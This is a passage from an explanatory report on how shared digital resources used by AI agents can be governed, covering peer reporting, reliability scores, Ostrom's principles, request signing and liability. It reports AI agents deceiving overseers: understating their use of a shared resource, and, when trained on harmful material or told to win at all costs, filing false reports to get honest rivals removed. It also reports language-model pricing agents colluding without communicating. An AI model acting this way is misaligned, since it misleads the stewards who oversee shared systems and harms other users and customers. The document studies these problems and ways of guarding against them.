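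These lies were about attacks, but an agent that can gain by understating its catch has a similar motive, so a cap based on agents' own reports looks risky. Suppose five agents on GovSim's full lake each report taking 10 tons, but one actually took 20. The lake then regrows to 80 tons instead of 100. A steward who knows the growth rate can work out that someone took an extra 10 tons, but not who. Code hosts and registries can avoid this problem by counting requests themselves, although they still need to know which accounts belong together.

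Agents can also lie about each other. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let agents report rule-breakers in a fishery, a social media market and a contest between chatbots. Half of the agents in each group were bad actors, which the researchers had either trained on harmful material unrelated to the game, such as bad medical advice, or instructed to win at all costs.

At first, the platform removed every agent that anyone reported. In the social media and chatbot settings, agents with the harmful training filed many false reports, and the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the harmfully trained agents' reports were mostly accurate, perhaps because removing an overfisher left more fish for them. But agents instructed to win at all costs filed so many false reports that most of the fishers were removed within three rounds.

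Ye and Steinhardt then tried having a small language model check reports. In their most reliable system, each agent also has a reliability score:

(2 + v)/(3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that the checker has confirmed, f is the number it has rejected, and k sets how severe the penalty is. A new agent scores 2/3. With k = 3, one false report lowers the score to 1/3 and a second lowers it to 1/6. Returning to 2/3 would take 6 confirmed reports after one false report, or 18 after two. The platform checks an accusation only when the scores of the agents making it add up to at least 2/3, so an agent that repeatedly files false reports has less and less influence over what gets checked.

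The next table shows how well each system separated rule-breakers from other agents in the fishery. A score of 1 means the system did no better than chance.

| Treatment of reports | Harmful training | Told to win at all costs | Told to misuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Check each report first | 3.76 | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| Also remove anyone who files a false report | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.45 |
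| Use escalating reliability scores | 4.47 | 1.91 | 2.23 |

Removing false reporters worked well against agents that lied constantly, but it also removed honest agents that made a mistake. Escalating scores avoid this because a false report reduces an agent's influence but doesn't remove the agent from the group. Both systems depend on the platform's checker, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to fool it.

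### Ostrom's principles in these experiments

The experiments cover Ostrom's eight principles unevenly.

| Principle | Result with language models | Who enforced the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Untested: researchers chose the members | – |
| Proportional costs and benefits | Untested: Rehm's agents all had the same needs | – |
| Collective choice | Laws helped when fish were plentiful, with no clear effect under scarcity; elections helped | The simulation enforced laws; nobody enforced leaders' plans |
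| Monitoring | Peer reports helped when the platform checked them | The platform |
| Graduated sanctions | Untested against overuse; helped against false reports | The platform |
| Conflict resolution | Untested: no separate way to settle disputes | – |
| Recognition | Untested: the simulation accepted every valid law | – |
| Nested enterprises | Untested: each group governed itself alone | – |

*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the second principle by putting a price on use. It simulates farmers who share a river in Central Asia. Changing the farmers' payoffs influenced their behaviour more than telling language models to be altruistic did. But in the version with changed payoffs, a conventional program calculated the farmers' choices, so the result doesn't show how language models respond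 to prices.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues drew more directly on Ostrom in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025). In their simulated commons, agents copy successful peers and punish those who break the group's norms, without being told exactly how their actions affect their rewards. Bhandary and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that cooperative norms can emerge from this kind of social feedback.

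In other experiments, an outside enforcer usually enforced the rules. Relying on one is less of a problem for a code host than for an ocean fishery, because GitHub can run a rule on its own servers, while no tuna commission can automatically take back a catch. Agents could propose limits and leave the steward to apply them.

The fixed membership is harder to justify. Rehm's five agents always have five votes between them. If one operator could add six agents of its own, it would hold 6 of the 11 votes and could pass a law removing everyone else.

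## Rules across many operators: identity, responsibility and competition law

If one operator tells its agents to use less of a shared resource, its competitors may get most of the benefit, and restraint can disappear as users copy whoever earns more. Limits therefore have to apply to many operators at once, which is difficult when nobody governs all of them or knows who operates each agent.

### How far control reaches

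Reid and colleagues classify systems of agents by how much governance their operators share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs all the agents and can change any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules for a shared environment, such as an online marketplace. In open environments, agents interact with unknown parties over the internet and have no common authority. GitHub's logged-in users are closest to the federated case because they have all accepted its terms. Whoever scraped its search service from 600,000 IP addresses was operating in an open environment.

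One of their examples is a team of agents that share a daily allowance of requests to an online service. Suppose 20 agents share 10,000 requests, and each uses the service whenever that helps with its task. If the allowance runs out by noon, all 20 get stuck, including those that used little. A company that runs all the agents can give each one 500 requests. If the agents belong to 20 companies, somebody needs the authority to divide the allowance.

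Reid and colleagues think AI agents are especially prone to this failure because they may overlook the need to conserve a resource unless their instructions mention it. Even with such instructions, an agent may weigh present use against future use differently than its operator intended.

One proposal for federated systems is that the operators' agreement require usage limits or conservation goals for every agent, and that operators test their agents together in a simulation. The shared system itself can charge for use, assign quotas or ration. As total use rises, circuit breakers in the system can slow everyone down and eventually pause the whole system. No operator can put any of these controls in place alone.

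They want the circuit breakers' thresholds kept secret so that agents cannot push use to just below them. But agents in the simulated fishery did much better once they knew the safe amount, so a steward could publish each user's normal allowance and hide only the emergency threshold.

In open environments, nobody can impose such controls on everyone. An operator can cap its own agents' activity and treat all other agents as untrustworthy, but this protects the operator and does little to protect the shared resource.

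### One operator with many names

Per-user limits fail if one operator can pose as many users, which is called a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues report that researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, or about 88 agents per person. If a website allowed each agent 10 requests a minute, the average owner could make 880.

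Websites usually recognise a bot by its internet address or by the name it gives. Anyone can copy a name, and customers of a cloud company often use addresses that belonged to someone else before. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working group called Web Bot Auth that is designing a more reliable method. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

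1. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address and an expiry time, preferably no more than 24 hours ahead.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can count the request against that web address and apply a limit.

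The operator can replace its keys or move to another cloud company without losing its record. This could help a bot like Geneea's, which gave Wikimedia its name and a contact address but still got blocked.

A valid signature shows that whoever sent the request holds a key published at that address, but not who they are or whether they are honest. An operator can also abandon an address and set up another, which Meunier and Major do not try to prevent. If a website allows 20 requests a second per address, an operator with ten addresses gets 200. If new addresses start at 1 request a second and are allowed more over time, ten new ones get only 10. This makes new addresses less useful, but also slows honest newcomers.

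Most requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major stress that a website can infer nothing about the sender from this. A website that can handle 1,000 requests a second could reserve 800 for signed agents and leave 200 for all other requests. A scraper with 600,000 addresses could then use up only those 200, but people with ordinary browsers would have to compete with it for them.

The IETF working group's charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers websites that mainly serve people. It excludes interfaces meant for programs, including those that build tools use to reach package registries. Registries could use the same technique, but the standard is not designed for them.

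### Many users behind one agent

Signatures can also identify too large a group. When Maven Central refused downloads to Bitrise, builds failed for many customers who may each have used little. AI agents create the same problem because a server can identify the intermediary but not the user behind it, as Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, explains in *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026).

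One solution is for each customer of a platform to sign its own requests. Cloudflare has worked on this with the team behind AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. It has also proposed registries that list where to find each agent's keys. Anyone could publish one. A related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which an agent's operator states its identity, purpose and how many requests to expect. A steward could compare that figure with actual use.

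Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports a further step, a hashed user ID (a scrambled code that stands for an account) that lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent. A new coalition is taking agent identity to the IETF but has not named its members.

Adoption of request signing is still at an early stage. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six agents presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing that they were AI. According to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026), Meta began signing some of its Muse agent's requests around 12 October 2026, but few were signed by the end of that month. The working group had planned to submit its main standards for approval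 in April 2026, but was still revising a draft in September. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that machines make 57.4% of web requests.

### Privacy and gatekeepers

A signature that identifies an agent everywhere also makes it easier to track. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual person, because websites could use it to track that person. A hashed user ID would carry the same risk if it were identical on every website.

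Anonymous credentials could limit use without revealing who is asking. For example, a trusted issuer could give each person 100 one-time tokens a day. A website would accept each valid token once, but could not tell whose it was or link it to an earlier visit. Mozilla's *pact anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) says Apple's version has shown that such rate limits work. But it depends on checking the user's device, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worries about giving device makers that power. In *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era*, Mozilla describes work with Cloudflare and others on a system in which any website could vouch for users. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose something similar for agents.

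Tokens only move the problem of false identities to the issuer, which has to make sure that nobody collects extra batches. They also make graduated sanctions difficult, because a steward that cannot link two violations cannot punish the second more severely.

Small operators may benefit from signing, since publishing a key costs much less than buying a dedicated block of internet addresses. But signing could put newcomers at a disadvantage if websites admit only software on an approved list, because they would have to persuade whoever keeps the list. Under the programme in Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, operators apply to the company for recognition and must follow its policy. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper* objects that Cloudflare protects so many websites that it could shut a crawler out of much of the web. Cloudflare also sells AI services,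 so it might have to judge a competitor.

Open registries would reduce this danger if websites used several of them. But operators who run agents on their own machines may have nobody to vouch for them. Reid and colleagues point out that commercial platforms have no reason to issue identities to agents they do not control.

### Who pays for combined harm?

Suppose a service can handle 900 requests a second, and agents from 1,000 operators each send one in the same second. The service fails, causing $100,000 in damage. Each operator can truthfully say that its agent made no difference, because the service would also have failed with 999 requests. An equal share of the damage would be $100 per operator, probably less than the cost of suing.

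Terms of service apply before anything goes wrong, so a steward can set a limit, slow down whoever exceeds it and close accounts without proving which request caused an outage. However, terms bind only those who accept them, and a steward that writes them alone may also decide every dispute. Operators can sign a contract with each other that names an independent arbitrator and defines what counts as evidence.

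*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that when agents of different organisations fail together, there may be no single party that can observe all the causes. Reid and colleagues recommend that each organisation sign its own part of a shared log. A signature stops the organisation from later denying that it made an entry, though it doesn't prove that the entry is true.

Liability law can apply to people who never accepted any terms. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a US federal court ordered a company to stop copying eBay's auction listings with a bot. The bot made about 100,000 requests a day, at most about 1.5% of eBay's traffic. The court reasoned that if it allowed the bot, others would follow and together could overload the site. About 65 bots of that size would have doubled eBay's traffic.

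That reasoning suits a commons well, but later law narrowed it. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court ruled against Intel, which had sued a former employee for sending mass emails to its staff. The court held that the emails were not a trespass because they had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired how the computers worked. A steward whose service still runs normally may therefore struggle to win such a case against one modest user.

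Courts have sometimes dealt with many small polluters together. In *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), a New York court let a landowner sue 26 factories that were fouling a creek, although each added little pollution. But the landowner could find the factories because they stood beside the creek. Reid and colleagues leave open how the law should treat harm from agents when no single contributor is decisive.

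If courts could make users pay for exactly the harm they cause, liability would work as well as a price. In the congestion game, a user who had to compensate the other nine would have no incentive to take more, but each of the nine would have to sue over a loss of 5. A fee for each unit of use collects the same money without lawsuits, if the steward can measure use and find the payer.

### When restraint becomes a cartel

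The equation for the congestion game also describes a market. Suppose ten companies sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 100 − X when they sell X units in total. Company i sells x_i units and earns x_i(100 − X), the same as user i earned on the shared connection. If the companies agree to cut total sales from 91 to 50, they gain as much as the users did, but their customers lose. The table measures the customers' gain as the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they do pay.

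| Case | Units | Users' or companies' gain | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection, no restraint | 91 | 826 | – | 826 |
| Connection, agreed restraint | 50 | 2,500 | – | 2,500 |
| Market, competition | 91 | 826 | 4,132 | 4,959 |
| Market, agreed restraint | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 3,750 |

A promise to "take less" triples the value of the connection, because extra use slows everyone down. The same promise reduces the value of the market by about a quarter, since customers benefit when extra sales lower the price.

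Software can learn the harmful kind of restraint without being instructed to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues let simple learning algorithms set prices for competing simulated companies. The algorithms could not communicate, but they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then gradually raised them again. With two companies, the algorithms earned about 85% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. With four, they earned a little over half, so this kind of restraint also weakens as the group grows.

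Those algorithms needed long training, and competitors might have been able to exploit them. Language models avoid these obstacles. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the first experiments to test whether these models also collude. Reid and colleagues say simulations have shown that language models can collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which profit-seeking language models divided several markets among themselves without communicating directly.

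*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) questions how far such results carry over, because most studies use nearly identical agents in very simple markets. The evidence on shared fisheries has the same weakness. However, Reid and colleagues cite some evidence from real markets, a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms.

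To prevent collusion, Reid and colleagues suggest replacing agents' free conversation with messages in a fixed format and watching for companies that change prices together. Both controls could interfere with managing a commons. Agents in the simulated fishery needed to talk, and users who respond to the same shortage will all cut back at once, which could look like collusion. A fixed format could still carry the useful information. The radios in DARPA's contest exchanged messages about frequencies and performance, which was all they needed to share a band.

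### What the law allows

Competition law in the United States and the European Union generally prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it allows companies to react independently to one another's prices. Agents that openly agree to conserve a resource could therefore expose their operators to more legal risk than agents that learn to keep prices high without communicating.

Authorities have nevertheless accepted some joint restraint. In 1997, four companies that fished for Pacific whiting asked the US Justice Department about a plan to divide their fleet's quota among themselves. The department said it did not intend to challenge the plan. Regulators had already fixed the total catch, so dividing it would not reduce the supply of fish, and ending the race to fish was likely to reduce waste.

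EU law can allow an agreement that restricts competition if the agreement brings economic or technical benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. In 1999, the European Commission let washing machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models, partly because customers would save on electricity. The Commission's 2023 guidelines explain how the same conditions apply to sustainability agreements.

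By this logic, software companies that agreed to cache packages would probably face little legal risk, because they could build as much software as before with far fewer downloads. AI companies that agreed to limit how much computing they sell would face much more, even if they said they were relieving congestion. A steward that sets limits by itself avoids most of this risk, because there is no agreement between rivals.

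This makes Ostrom's third principle, that users help write the rules, harder to follow when the users are competitors. The whiting case suggests a compromise in which an independent body sets the total and the users only divide it. Package registries might attract scrutiny if they fixed their fees jointly, but so far each has set its own.

### Local limits or common rules?

Tom Loosemore of the consultancy Public Digital favours limits set by each service. In *Know Your Agent* (2026), he advises organisations to check agents' signatures but also to cap what any request can do, because some agents will look exactly like the customer. Reyzelman, in *Intent, Not Identity* (2026), likewise argues that knowing who is asking doesn't settle whether to let them in. Each steward also knows its own capacity best, and a mistake in its limits affects only its own users.

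Reid and colleagues argue for common infrastructure because neither single organisations nor voluntary groups can issue identities that everyone trusts, or stop a failure that spreads across several platforms. Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues security certificates to websites, solved a similar problem, but agents have no equivalent. Reid and colleagues think a standards body with government funding may be best placed to organise one, though they make no recommendations on regulation.

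The two approaches are compatible if an operator can prove its identity in the same way to every service it uses, while each service sets its own limits. A uniform limit would make little sense, because traffic that barely affects GitHub could overwhelm a small registry. Binding rules are easier to justify when one operator's settings endanger people outside the service it uses, as with the data centres that disconnected from the Virginia grid.

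Agents that share an identity can also fail together. If an operator's published keys become unreachable, websites without a stored copy can no longer verify any of its agents. If someone steals a key, websites keep accepting it until they refresh their copies, and Meunier and Major's protocol has no faster way to cancel it.
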